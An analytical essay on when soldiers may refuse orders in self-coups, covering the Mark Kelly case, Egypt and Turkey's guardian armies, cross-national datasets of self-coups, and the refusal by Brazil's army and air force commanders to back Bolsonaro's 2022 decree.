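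In everyday disputes, an objection procedure would let a soldier question an order without immediately risking a charge of disobedience, and give a superior the chance to correct an honest mistake. It is less suited to a self-coup. Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours, so any review would have to be very fast, and it would be useless if the officer who gave the order also judged the objection. The ministry was considering putting the detailed procedure in a presidential decree, which a future president could rewrite before declaring martial law. A list of refusable orders is also less suited to a self-coup, because the soldier would still have to decide whether the declaration of martial law was illegal. The original bill's promise to protect the careers of soldiers who refuse may do more good, since it would make refusing less risky even if the law remained unclear.

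### The lawmakers' video and the case of Mark Kelly

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former national security officials, published a video addressed to the US military and intelligence agencies. They told service members they could refuse illegal orders and accused the administration of pitting them against American citizens. The six included Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a retired Navy captain. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that President Trump called the video seditious behavior "punishable by DEATH".

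The Pentagon acted against Kelly because he was the only military retiree in the group. Retired regular officers who receive military pay remain subject to the military code, but most people who leave the service before retirement do not. In January 2026 Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings to reduce his retirement rank and pay. Hegseth relied on articles of the code that prohibit conduct unbecoming an officer and conduct that harms good order and discipline, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech*. OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment for call to resist* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors also sought criminal charges over the video, but a grand jury refused to indict.

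Kelly sued, and on February 12 Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the Pentagon's measures while the case continued. Leon found that Kelly was likely to win his First Amendment free-speech claim. The government had relied on the doctrine that serving members of the military have weaker speech rights because armed forces need obedience and discipline. Leon replied that no court had ever applied that doctrine to retirees. He also quoted a brief in which 41 former military leaders said that many veterans were already staying out of public debate for fear of official reprisal. In the same brief, the former leaders called Kelly's remark a "restatement of a settled principle of military law", according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*.

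A three-judge federal appeals panel heard the government's appeal on May 7, 2026. The government argued that Kelly had in effect encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied, "He never did say those words," according to Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon’s Empty Case Against Mark Kelly*. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that Pillard and Judge Florence Pan seemed likely to side with Kelly, while Judge Karen Henderson appeared sympathetic to the government. The court had not ruled by mid-June, according to the case history in Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026), so Leon's injunction remained in force.

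A government victory could make the duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders less familiar, though it would not remove that duty, because the case is about what retired officers may say. Serving officers have limited freedom to discuss such matters in public, and retirees can explain them with some authority. Fewer retirees would do so if the Pentagon could cut their pensions for it.

The video gave troops little practical help. News From The States reported that Kelly's lawyer pointed out in court filings that it did not identify any specific orders or operations. That helps Kelly's defense, because it is hard to show that he encouraged disobedience to a lawful order when he named none. But the video also did not explain to soldiers how to recognize an illegal order or what they risked by guessing wrong.

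### Lawful orders that damage democracy

The rules on unlawful orders do not settle how soldiers should respond to an order that is arguably lawful but harms democracy. Suppose a statute gives a president wide discretion to deploy troops against disorder, and the president uses it to send patrols into opposition cities just before an election. No court has ruled against the deployment, and the patrols are under orders to harm nobody. An officer may be convinced that the purpose is to frighten voters, but a court could well find the order lawful, and refusing it could then be a crime.

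The argument for obeying is that the civilians' right to be wrong covers orders like this one. Voters can correct a president who abuses a lawful power, and so can courts, by narrowing the power or striking down its use. Officers have no special training in what democracy requires, and nobody elected them to decide. They may also be partisan, and partisans tend to see the other side's policies as threats to democracy. A country can repeal a bad law or reverse a bad deployment fairly quickly, but it is much harder to get rid of an army used to deciding which lawful orders to obey.

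El Salvador offers some support for relying on the courts. In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele entered the Legislative Assembly with about 50 armed soldiers and police to pressure lawmakers into approving a loan for his security plan. He gave them a week and threatened to dissolve the assembly. The armed forces backed him, but a few days later the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution. Pion-Berlin and colleagues report that he withdrew the threat and the assembly went back to work. But in May 2021 a new legislature controlled by Bukele's party dismissed the judges of the court's constitutional chamber, and their replacements soon allowed him to run for re-election despite a constitutional ban on consecutive terms.

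The case for obedience is weakest when an order damages the institutions that are supposed to correct mistakes, as the patrols would if they kept many people from voting. Pion-Berlin and colleagues add that a president can do considerable harm to national security and democratic norms before the next election. Voters and courts therefore cannot always be relied on to put things right afterward, though this does not show that officers should decide which orders are harmful.

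Resignation is a possible compromise between an officer's conscience and civilians' right to decide, because officers who resign withdraw their own help without stopping an elected government from carrying out its policy. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (Feaver, 2015) describes a dispute over when resignation is proper. Don Snider, James Dubik and James Burk had argued that, in a limited set of cases, a senior officer could resign over a legal order that violated professional duty. The political scientist James Golby accepted that such cases might exist in theory, but could not find a plausible real one that met the criteria.

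Golby also thought that debating resignation distracted from the advice officers give before a decision. Civilians who expect generals to resign in protest will trust them less and may stop consulting them. He wanted officers to present a wide range of options, including some they would prefer not to carry out, and to be frank about what was feasible. Feaver found this advice convincing but asked what officers should do when civilians press them to say what the civilians want to hear.

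That question matters a great deal in a backsliding democracy, where the leader may want legal cover more than advice. There is little trust left to protect by staying quiet, so Golby's objection is weaker. But few people in uniform can resign at will. An American officer can resign only if the service accepts, and enlisted soldiers are bound by contracts. Resignation is most realistic for senior officers who already qualify for retirement, while the soldiers who would patrol the streets have to obey or risk a court-martial.

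Those who defend dissent would let officers do more than leave. Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that the military may oppose presidential commands that are illegal or manifestly immoral. For the second ground, they cite Milburn, the Marine officer who defended disobedience to immoral orders. They also cite a 2021 article by David Pion-Berlin and Andrew Ivey to argue that officers may dissent from orders that undermine democratic safeguards or individual rights and freedoms. They do not consider such dissent inherently insubordinate, but they want officers to use it rarely and cautiously. They also think officers should stay out of politics but are obliged to understand the political effects of what a president asks them to do.

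Protecting democratic safeguards is a narrower ground for refusal than Milburn's. An officer can find almost any war or budget cut immoral, and under Milburn's test the officer must weigh harms and benefits that elected politicians are supposed to weigh. Asking whether an order would stop a legislature from meeting or citizens from voting leaves less room for personal opinion. In the example of the patrols, though, the officer would still have to infer the president's motive and predict how voters would react. Given that uncertainty, private objection, a request for written legal justification, or a warning to legislators through lawful channels would be more appropriate than outright refusal. American military law would also not protect an officer who disobeyed a lawful order to protect democracy.

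### Armies that appoint themselves guardians

Armies have often claimed to be defending democracy or the constitution when they removed elected governments. Egypt's elected president, Mohamed Morsi, gave his opponents real cause for alarm in November 2012 when he decreed that judges could not overturn his decisions, though he withdrew much of the decree within weeks. After enormous protests against him the following June, the army gave the politicians 48 hours to resolve the crisis. On July 3, 2013, the defense minister, General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, removed Morsi, suspended the constitution and installed the head of the constitutional court as interim president.

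Sisi presented Morsi's removal as a response to the people's demands. Six weeks later, security forces killed more than 800 people while clearing a camp in Cairo where Morsi's supporters were protesting. Sisi won the presidency in 2014 with about 97% of the official vote. Constitutional amendments in 2019 let him stay in office longer and gave the armed forces a duty to safeguard the constitution and democracy.

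Turkey's officers had a longer record as guardians. They saw themselves as protectors of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and a 1961 law required the armed forces to protect the republic as the constitution defined it. Between 1960 and 1997 the military forced out four elected governments, twice by seizing power directly.

The coup of 1960 is the hardest of these to dismiss. The government of Adnan Menderes had set up a parliamentary commission with sweeping powers to investigate the opposition, and the constitution that followed the coup was in many ways more liberal than the old one. But the new rulers hanged Menderes and two of his ministers. In 1971 the generals forced a government to resign by sending it a memorandum. They took power again in 1980, citing their duty as guardians, and oversaw the writing of a much more restrictive constitution. In 1997 they used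 the National Security Council, where commanders sat with ministers, to press demands that led the Islamist prime minister Necmettin Erbakan to resign.

Egyptian and Turkish officers could have defended some of these actions by pointing to threats to democratic safeguards. Morsi's decree did undermine the courts, and Menderes's commission did threaten the opposition. Officers therefore need a limit on what they may do even when they have good reason to dissent. One defensible limit is that they may refuse to help carry out a particular order, but may not use force to decide who governs.

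Indonesia in 2001 shows how that limit can work. President Abdurrahman Wahid, facing impeachment, declared a state of emergency to close the legislature, and the armed forces refused to back him. The country's highest assembly then removed him, and the vice president took over under the constitution. In Egypt, Sisi himself removed President Morsi and suspended the constitution that would have determined the succession, which went well beyond declining an order.

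The limit will not always separate refusal from intervention clearly. A government may fall because soldiers refuse to defend it from a crowd, and officers can encourage the crowd or tell it in advance that they will stand aside. But the limit does rule out the ultimatums and seizures of power in Egypt and Turkey, whatever the officers believed about the governments they removed.

### Letting courts judge doubtful orders

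Grewal recommends that militaries and parliaments be able to refer doubtful orders to a court, which would relieve officers of much of this judgment. A commander would need only to recognize that an order's legality was seriously in doubt, and could then ask judges to decide. An officer who did not carry out an order after a court ruled against it would be obeying the law as judges had interpreted it, and would be harder to accuse of taking sides. If the court upheld the order, the officer would have much less reason to claim a guardian's role.

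American law provides no such procedure. In 2016 Nathan Smith, an Army captain serving in Kuwait, asked a federal court whether Congress had authorized the war against the Islamic State. He thought the war was illegal and feared that taking part would violate his oath. The district court dismissed the case, holding that Smith had no standing to sue and that the issue was a political question. An American soldier usually has to disobey first and argue about legality at the court-martial. Even then, as New found, the judge may decline to rule on the president's authority.

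German soldiers can take complaints about orders to military service courts, but the procedure is meant for ordinary grievances. A soldier must carry out the disputed order and wait until a night has passed before filing a complaint, by which time a self-coup on the scale of Yoon's could be over.

Referring an order to a court would help in a self-coup only if the order were suspended until the court ruled. That would give generals a new way to delay policies they disliked, so the procedure would need a narrow scope and a short deadline. It might cover only orders to use troops against a legislature, a court, an election or the country's own citizens, with a ruling due within a day or two. Even a short suspension could be dangerous during a real insurrection, so judges would need the power to lift it within hours. Soldiers would still have to refuse a manifestly unlawful order without waiting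 for a judge.

The proposal also depends on a court that is independent and able to sit. Bukele's allies replaced the judges who had ruled against him, and judges chosen that way could approve an unlawful order. Tunisia's 2014 constitution provided for a constitutional court that could review the president's use of emergency powers, but politicians never agreed on its members. When the president ordered the army to shut the parliament in 2021, the generals therefore had no such court to ask whether the order was lawful.

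## Whether the armed forces decide if a self-coup succeeds

When a president shuts a legislature, judges can rule the act unconstitutional and legislators can try to impeach the president. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke argues that presidents weigh this risk before attempting a self-coup, and that retaliation by either branch ends the attempt. Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that Helmke leaves out the armed forces, whose support can let a president ignore the courts and the legislature. After comparing self-coups around the world, they conclude that military backing separates the attempts that succeed from those that fail.

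### Nine self-coups in democracies

Pion-Berlin and colleagues took their list from the Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois that had recorded 943 coups and self-coups between 1949 and 2019. They recoded these events, dropped some that looked more like ordinary coups, and kept 31 self-coups. They then used a second dataset to sort the self-coups by type of government. Their table has 33 events, probably because it runs to 2021 and includes El Salvador in 2020 and the United States in 2021.

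Dictators succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts, or 86%. Leaders of presidential democracies succeeded in only 2 of 7. Both attempts in parliamentary democracies succeeded. Because many dictators face legislatures and courts that approve whatever they do, the comparison then narrows to nine self-coups in countries that were at least minimally democratic. Sorted by the military's role and the result, the nine cases look like this:

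| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Military backed the leader | 3 (Pakistan 1958, Uruguay 1973, Peru 1992) | 1 (El Salvador 2020) |
| Military did not back the leader | 0 | 5 (Guatemala 1993, Indonesia 2001, Ecuador 2005, the Gambia 2016, United States 2021) |

If military backing made no difference, all three successes would still fall among the four backed attempts about one time in 21. That is some evidence of a link, but a different outcome in one case could weaken it badly. If one of the five leaders without backing had also succeeded, a pattern at least that strong would occur by chance one time in six.

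Several of the nine cases are also open to dispute. Good Authority's *Was the U.S. Capitol riot really a coup?* argues that the attack of January 6, 2021 was not a coup, because a coup uses state forces and the armed attackers were civilians. Without that case, the probability of getting the pattern by chance rises from one in 21 to one in 14. The Gambia may not have been a democracy, since its president, Yahya Jammeh, had seized power in a 1994 military coup and ruled for 22 years.

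In two of the three successful self-coups, the military later removed the president. President Iskander Mirza of Pakistan declared martial law in October 1958 and put the army chief, Ayub Khan, in charge of it. Ayub forced him out within three weeks. In Uruguay, President Juan María Bordaberry closed the congress in 1973, and the generals removed him three years later. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count both attempts as successful because the legislatures stayed shut. A president who needs the army to close a legislature may come to depend on the army to stay in office, and of the three presidents, only Alberto Fujimori of Peru avoided this for long.

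El Salvador is the only case where the military supported the leader and the attempt still failed, because President Bukele backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him. The nine-case comparison lists this as a temporary success followed by failure, which may explain why the table of regime types has four democratic successes rather than three.

Bukele's case is a weak counterexample. He wanted the assembly to vote more than he wanted to close it, and he gave way without asking the soldiers to defy the court, so nobody knows whether they would have. He also stayed in office, so the case does not fit Pion-Berlin and colleagues' definition of a failed attempt, which requires that the president give up power afterward. At most, the case suggests that a leader with armed support may still decide that defying a court is not worth the consequences.

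### Why other researchers count more self-coups

In January 2021 the Washington Post reported an estimate of 148 self-coup attempts since 1946, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. The most likely source is Colpus, a dataset of coups that the political scientists John Chin, David Carter and Joe Wright were then preparing. Chin and Wright have since counted 46 attempts by elected leaders from the end of the Second World War to December 2024, which could be the same 38 attempts, updated with later events and revisions.

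Goldsmith counted 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, almost the same total, by combining eight datasets with original research. Another 90 candidates did not fully meet the criteria. Because the two counts cover different periods and use different rules, the totals could be nearly equal even if the lists disagree about many events. Goldsmith found that researchers had not agreed even on where and when self-coups had happened.

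Much of the gap between 31 and nearly 150 probably comes from how widely researchers search and what they include. The Cline Center records coups of every kind, and self-coups are a small part of its list. Its director, Scott Althaus, later told Illinois News Bureau, the university's press office, that the list had reached 40 self-coups among 975 events. By February 2026 the center had added 67 more coups of all types to the *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2022), 47 of which it found by checking the Colpus dataset.

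Chin and Wright include many attempts that do not involve closing a legislature. Only a quarter of the self-coups they list in democracies involved an emergency declaration, and about one in five leaders suspended or annulled the constitution. Election interference and attacks on opposition parties are much more common. They exclude changes that follow constitutional procedure, such as the extension of Bolivia's presidential term limits in 2017, which the courts approved.

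The success rate depends heavily on which list of self-coups is used. Chin and Wright find that more than four in five of the 46 self-coups by elected leaders on their list succeeded, which means at least 37 successes and at most nine failures. In the smaller study, three or four of the nine succeeded. If both lists classify events in roughly the same way, the smaller study includes most of the failures but at most about a tenth of the successes.

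This gap in the evidence is serious because the argument depends on what soldiers did in the successful cases. A president who rigs a count or jails an opponent may need only police, prosecutors and election officials, while the army stays in its barracks. If many of the thirty or so missing self-coups succeeded this way, a leader can manage without the military's active help, though perhaps not against its opposition. The nine cases are most informative about the more dramatic self-coups, in which a president openly attacks a legislature, a court or an election result.

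The lists also disagree about particular events. Chin and Wright know of only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup and finished the term. He was Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, who had to accept an early election in 1996 after a flawed vote in 1994. Bukele also served out his term, so they evidently do not count his 2020 confrontation with the assembly as a failed self-coup.

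### Leaders whom the army backed or refused

Two Peruvian presidents tried to close congress thirty years apart, with opposite results. In 1992 Fujimori's party had few seats, and congress resisted decrees giving him extraordinary powers to fight terrorism. On April 5 he dissolved congress and shut the courts. Tanks surrounded the congress building and soldiers kept lawmakers out. A compliant new congress followed, and Fujimori governed until 2000.

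In December 2022 President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced that he was dissolving the congress, hours before it was due to vote on removing him. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police jointly declared that they would not support a breach of the constitution. With no soldiers enforcing the decree, the congress met and removed Castillo the same day, and police arrested him.

In July 2021, President Kais Saied of Tunisia froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister. Troops blocked the entrance when the speaker tried to get in. They hardly had to use force, since closing a parliament can take little more than a few vehicles at the gate and officers willing to leave them there. Saied later rewrote the constitution to give the presidency far more power.

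The army's position was less settled in Guatemala. President Jorge Serrano was under investigation for corruption and feared impeachment when he announced in May 1993 that he was dissolving the congress and the Supreme Court. The army did not stop him at first. The Constitutional Court then ruled against him, protests spread, and the United States suspended aid. The army enforced the court's decision, and Serrano left office about a week after his announcement.

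In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez declared a state of emergency and tried to dismiss the entire Supreme Court. Large crowds demanded his resignation, and Congress voted to depose him. The commanders withdrew their support only after that vote. Indonesia's armed forces refused to back President Wahid earlier, before the assembly removed him, but impeachment proceedings against him were already under way.

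### Why neglected armies may be easier to recruit

In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Grewal argues that weak and apolitical armies are more likely to help with a self-coup than powerful and politicized ones. Part of the reason is self-interest, since a president can offer a great deal to officers who have had little money or influence. Before moving against the parliament, Saied appointed a military doctor as health minister, put the armed forces in charge of the response to Covid-19, and promoted top officers to ranks rarely seen in Tunisia.

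Professional habits also affect whether officers refuse. An officer used to staying out of politics may see refusal itself as a political act, as the Tunisian general did. Grewal thinks the more politicized armies of Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil had fewer qualms about refusing.

In Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?*, Grewal reports a test of the idea on countries that had moved from dictatorship to democracy. The test measures the armed forces' power by the share of the budget that the old dictatorship spent on them. Takeovers by elected leaders were about three times more likely in democracies that inherited marginalized armies than in those that inherited empowered ones. But among 80 transitions between 1950 and 2010, those with the most powerful armies were almost four times more likely to fall to a military coup, and had a 40% chance of doing so within ten years.

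These figures fit the theory but do not show that soldiers caused the takeovers. They compare how often elected leaders seized power, not how often an army received an order and obeyed it. Countries with weak armies may also have weak courts or parties. A measure based on the last dictator's spending is also of little use in a long-established democracy, where no living officer has served a dictator.

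A politicized army may find it easier to refuse to support a self-coup, but it may also find it easier to join one for its own reasons. Peru's army had governed the country from 1968 to 1980, and it backed Fujimori in 1992. Years of economic crisis had cut its pay and equipment, which may have made his offer attractive. Pakistan's army went from helping a president to replacing him.

If neglected officers comply because they expect to gain, foreign governments can try to change that expectation. Grewal recommends suspending aid to armies that help with self-coups, as some donors already do after military coups. The United States has extended its aid-suspension rule to civilian coups in which the military plays a decisive role, but Grewal wants it to cover presidents who expand their powers as well. After Saied's takeover, Washington cut military aid to Tunisia gradually and only by half,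 and the State Department certified to Congress that the Tunisian military remained apolitical and professional. Officers elsewhere could reasonably conclude that they would face little penalty for helping a president close a parliament.

### What officers expect other officers to do

An officer's decision depends on what the officer expects others to do, as well as on personal interests and beliefs, because a commander who refuses alone may simply be removed from command. The political scientist Naunihal Singh examines a similar problem in *Seizing Power* (2014), a book about military coups that draws on interviews in Ghana. Singh argues that most officers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers and ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do and joins the side that looks likely to win. Plotters therefore try to make their success seem certain, for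 example by seizing the national broadcaster and announcing that the whole army supports them, whether or not it does.

One commander's willingness to refuse an order can determine whether others refuse too. Suppose five commanders receive an order to surround a parliament. Colonel A will refuse even if nobody else does. Colonel B will refuse once one other commander has, C once two have, D once three have, and E once four have. A's refusal leads B to refuse, then C, D and E, and the parliament stays open. If A were slightly more cautious and would refuse only after someone else had, nobody would go first and all five would carry out the order, even though the other four were as willing to refuse as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in crowds in 1978.

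Two armies with nearly the same beliefs can therefore behave in opposite ways, which makes it hard to predict from an army's history whether it will support a self-coup. This also explains why an early public refusal by a senior commander can matter so much, because hesitant officers then know they will not be alone. The leader does better if commanders cannot talk to one another before the troops move.

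Rank affects who can shape these expectations. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) records 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Officers who belonged to the political elite, such as chiefs of staff and defense ministers from the military, succeeded much more often than officers outside it. That fits Singh's theory, because a chief of staff can summon commanders and send orders through normal channels, while a captain has to persuade strangers.

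A president attempting a self-coup starts with even greater advantages. The orders come from the lawful commander-in-chief and travel down the usual chain of command, so each officer will expect the others to obey. Officers who want to stop the self-coup have to persuade the others to disobey, whereas in a military coup the plotters have to persuade other officers to break with the government. This may help explain why 75% of self-coup attempts in the Cline Center's data succeed, compared with 56% of military coup attempts, according to the Illinois News Bureau.

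That advantage lasts only while the president seems likely to win. Chin and Wright found that leaders who fail at a self-coup nearly always lose office soon afterward. They can therefore rarely punish the officers who refused.

### Whether soldiers decide the outcome or desert a losing leader

Singh's theory raises a problem for the claim that military support decides whether a self-coup succeeds. If officers join whichever side looks stronger, an army may refuse to back a leader because the leader is already weak, in which case the self-coup would have failed anyway.

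Weak leaders may fail both to win over the army and to stay in power, without one failure causing the other. The nine cases give some support to this view. Of the five leaders without military backing, two were trying to avoid impeachment (Serrano and Wahid) and two had lost elections (Jammeh and Trump). None of the four with military backing was in such trouble, though Pakistan's president feared losing the next election. Two leaders outside the nine fit the same pattern. Castillo, who lacked military backing, faced removal within hours, while Saied, who had it, faced no such threat.

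Popularity could also explain part of the result, because soldiers asked to act against an unpopular legislature have less reason to fear crowds or a later trial. Polls in 1992 found that large majorities of Peruvians favored closing the congress, and crowds celebrated in Tunis the night Saied suspended the parliament. Castillo, by contrast, had already survived two attempts to impeach him and could not hold his cabinet together.

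The order of events also counts against the simplest version of the claim, that the armed forces decide the outcome. In Guatemala, the army moved against Serrano after the court, the protesters and foreign donors had. In Ecuador, it abandoned Gutiérrez after the congress had voted. The Gambia's army chief wavered, then said his troops would not fight the West African force that had come to remove Jammeh. Pion-Berlin and colleagues classify all three as military refusal, a label that would also cover an army that stopped a strong president on the first day.

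Yet an army that waits to see who is winning can still decide the outcome. Guatemala's Constitutional Court could not enforce its ruling without help, and Serrano might have outlasted the protests if soldiers had kept the congress shut. Peru in 1992 is a clearer example, because tanks blocked lawmakers from meeting to vote against Fujimori. Civilian resistance can convince officers that a leader will lose, and when they desert, the leader loses the force that might have secured victory. Both the resistance and the desertion matter, but nine cases are too few to say how much each contributed.

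Military support is also not always enough. GIGA notes that researchers agree a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security forces. But it attributes the 2024 failure in South Korea to resistance from opposition parties and citizens, since the president had loyal officers in the crucial commands. Chin and Wright call overt military support helpful but not always decisive, because a self-coup needs party allies as well as officers. They find that most failures occur when military and party elites defect.

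The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a leader who wants to close a legislature by force needs soldiers or police willing to hold the building, and probably needs the rest of the army not to intervene. All nine cases are consistent with this. But most of the refusals came when the leader was already in trouble, so there is little direct evidence about how an army would respond to a popular president with a united party.

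Datasets of self-coup attempts may omit the most informative cases of military refusal. A president who learns in private that the generals will not help can drop the plan, and the datasets will not include it. Presidents who go ahead without military support tend to be desperate or badly informed, which makes their failure less surprising. Comparing only the attempts could therefore exaggerate how often refusal defeats a leader who would otherwise have won, while missing every case in which a leader made no attempt because they expected the military to refuse.

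## Brazil in 2022, where two of three service commanders refused

On October 30, 2022, President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil narrowly lost a runoff election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Before Lula took office on January 1, Bolsonaro tried to persuade the heads of the three armed services to support a decree that would have kept him in power. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes of the army and Lieutenant Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior of the air force refused. Both told police that Admiral Almir Garnier Santos of the navy had offered his support. Bolsonaro never signed the decree.

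Refusals this early usually stay private. This one became public because police seized drafts and messages, one of Bolsonaro's aides made a plea deal, and both commanders who refused gave evidence.

### The draft decree

After the election, Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside army bases and called for the military to intervene, while Bolsonaro summoned the commanders to the presidential residence. According to JURIST's *Former Brazil military officials say former president Bolsonaro called meetings*, Freire Gomes told police that Bolsonaro proposed a commission to examine the legality of the election and mentioned emergency powers.

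Baptista told police that Bolsonaro raised three powers in Brazil's constitution. None of them allows a president to annul an election. A law-and-order operation puts soldiers on police duty. A state of defense restricts some rights in a limited area, and Congress must vote on it soon afterward. A state of siege can suspend more rights across the country, but Congress must authorize it first.

The draft used these powers as legal cover. It would have placed the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections, under a state of defense and created a commission to look for irregularities in the vote, according to the newspaper Correio Braziliense (2025). Bolsonaro edited the text, according to the indictment quoted in O Jacaré's *PGR* (2025). Mauro Cid, the aide who made the plea deal, said Bolsonaro called for a new presidential election and cut the planned arrests to one, that of Justice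 Alexandre de Moraes, who headed the electoral court.

On December 7 Bolsonaro showed a draft of the decree to Freire Gomes, Garnier and the defense minister, General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira. A week later Nogueira called in all three commanders to discuss it. Reuters' *Former Brazil military chiefs implicate Bolsonaro in coup conspiracy* (2024) reports that Freire Gomes and Baptista asked whether the text meant that Lula could not take office. Nogueira did not answer, and the two refused to consider the decree.

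### Two accounts of an arrest threat

Baptista told police that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes described a milder warning. In extracts published in Brasil de Fato's *Ex-comandantes de Exército e FAB confirmam golpismo de Bolsonaro* (2024), he said he had made clear that the army would accept no break with the constitutional order and that Bolsonaro could be held criminally liable.

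Both men testified before the Supreme Court in May 2025. Freire Gomes denied threatening an arrest, while Baptista repeated that Freire Gomes had done so, "very calmly". Correio Braziliense treated the denial as a reversal, but in the extracts from his earlier police interview, Freire Gomes had spoken of criminal liability, not arrest.

Freire Gomes changed his account of Garnier. He had told police that the admiral signalled support for the plan. In court, he said Garnier had merely shown respect for the commander-in-chief, according to WSWS's *Trial of ex-president Bolsonaro for fascist coup bid advances in Brazil* (2025), an article on a socialist news site. Moraes, who oversaw the case despite being one of the plot's intended victims, told Freire Gomes that he had misrepresented the truth to either the police or the court. Baptista testified that Garnier had put troops at Bolsonaro's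 disposal, which Garnier denied.

Baptista and Freire Gomes may have been describing the same conversation, since a warning about prosecution is similar to a warning about arrest. But the difference matters, because a threat of arrest comes much closer to a military coup. Freire Gomes had a reason to play down any threat, because many officers sympathized with Bolsonaro. Baptista may also have exaggerated what Freire Gomes said.

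### What the court found

The court could convict Bolsonaro without settling who was right about the arrest threat, because both commanders agreed that he had shown them drafts and sought their support. Brazilian law makes it a crime to attempt, by violence or serious threat, to overthrow the government or abolish democratic rule. The prosecutor-general's office (PGR) said in its closing argument that such an attempt does not require a signed order, and that the crime was already under way once the president and the defense minister had summoned the commanders to present the plan.

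Four of the five justices on the panel voted to convict. In *The Bolsonaro Trial Has Far-Reaching Consequences for Democracy*, Meyer and Bustamante (2025) explain that Moraes treated the meetings as part of a longer campaign that included false claims about voting machines, police roadblocks in areas that favored Lula, a plot to kill Moraes himself, and the attack on government buildings in Brasília on January 8, 2023. Justice Luiz Fux dissented, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction and that the January attackers were a disorderly mob unconnected to any plot by Bolsonaro.

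### Why the army's answer mattered most

Brazil's army is larger than its navy and air force combined, and its regional commands cover the whole country. To stop Lula from taking office, the plotters would have had to hold Brasília and probably overcome resistance from governors, judges and crowds elsewhere. The navy's marines could have seized some buildings but not controlled a country of more than 200 million people, and the air force has few ground troops. Garnier's offer was of little use unless the army joined.

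Baptista told police that the coup would possibly have gone through if Freire Gomes, the army commander, had agreed, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Ex-comandantes reforçam suspeitas e implicam Bolsonaro em investigação de trama golpista*. Moraes also attributed the plan's failure to the army commander's lack of support, Newsday reported. Baptista's own refusal mattered less militarily, but it meant Freire Gomes did not have to refuse alone.

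Freire Gomes may get too much personal credit. The Federal Police concluded that most of the high command had also resisted, according to O Jacaré's *Bolsonaro atuou de forma direta e efetiva para tentar golpe, diz PF* (2024). If so, he could refuse with some confidence that other generals would support him, and a commander who had agreed might have struggled to persuade them to join.

Neither commander disobeyed an order, because Bolsonaro had not yet given one. According to the PGR, he planned to sign the decree as soon as he had the armed forces' support. Meanwhile, other officers were preparing for violence. General Mário Fernandes had written a plan to kill Lula, Moraes and the vice president-elect, which he later described as an exercise of imagination. The PGR said that members of the group took weapons to Brasília and got close to Moraes, but stopped because the expected decree never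 came. Meyer and Bustamante say instead that the group stopped because Moraes changed his route that day. If the PGR is right, the commanders' refusal may have saved Moraes's life.

### Pressure on the two who refused

Bolsonaro had appointed all three commanders. He replaced the heads of all three services in 2021, and he chose Freire Gomes in 2022 after moving the previous army chief to the defense ministry. He could have replaced Freire Gomes too, but by the December meetings he had less than four weeks left in office. He also met the head of the army's land operations command, who might have been able to help him bypass Freire Gomes. Prosecutors charged that general with joining the plot, but the Supreme Court acquitted him for lack of evidence.

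The plotters also tried to pressure commanders who refused. On November 28, a letter to Freire Gomes, the army commander, began to circulate. It was presented as the work of serving officers. He told police that it was meant to push him into joining the coup, and that a passage about cowardice referred to him. He ordered an inquiry and said the army had punished some of those involved.

General Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's running mate, encouraged attacks on both commanders. In messages quoted by IHU (2024), he agreed with an ally's proposal to throw Freire Gomes to the lions, called Baptista a traitor, and told the ally to make life hell for Baptista and his family.

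The PGR argued that the camps outside army bases were part of the same effort, because the plotters expected disorder to persuade the army and air force to step in. Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace a week after Lula took office, but the armed forces did not seize power.

### Why the two commanders refused

Professional norms are the most flattering explanation for the refusals. The Federal Police said the two men had stayed loyal to democratic rule, and Baptista told Bolsonaro there was no sign of fraud in the election, according to Congresso em Foco's *Íntegra do depoimento do ex-chefe da Aeronáutica sobre plano golpista de Bolsonaro*. But both men had strong reason to present themselves to investigators as defenders of the constitution.

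The commanders had been more accommodating in public. On November 11 all three signed a statement that criticized possible excesses by protesters and possible restrictions on rights by public officials. Many Brazilians read it as support for the camps, and Cid told Freire Gomes in an audio message that the statement had helped keep them going. Freire Gomes told police that this reading was wrong. He also said he had no legal basis for clearing the camps, because no court had ordered it and the army's lawyers thought the army could only protect its own property and personnel.

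The commanders' doubts that a coup would succeed better explain why they tolerated the camps but refused to join a coup. They risked little by allowing the camps, but joining a coup could have sent them to prison. Freire Gomes told Bolsonaro that nothing more could be done about the election result. The electoral court had confirmed Lula's victory, and foreign governments had recognized it.

Institutional interest also favored refusal. The armed forces had gained posts and influence under Bolsonaro, and Congress largely left them to manage their own affairs. They could expect to keep much of that autonomy under Lula, but a failed coup would have put it at risk. This fits Grewal's argument that politicized armies have fewer qualms about refusing.

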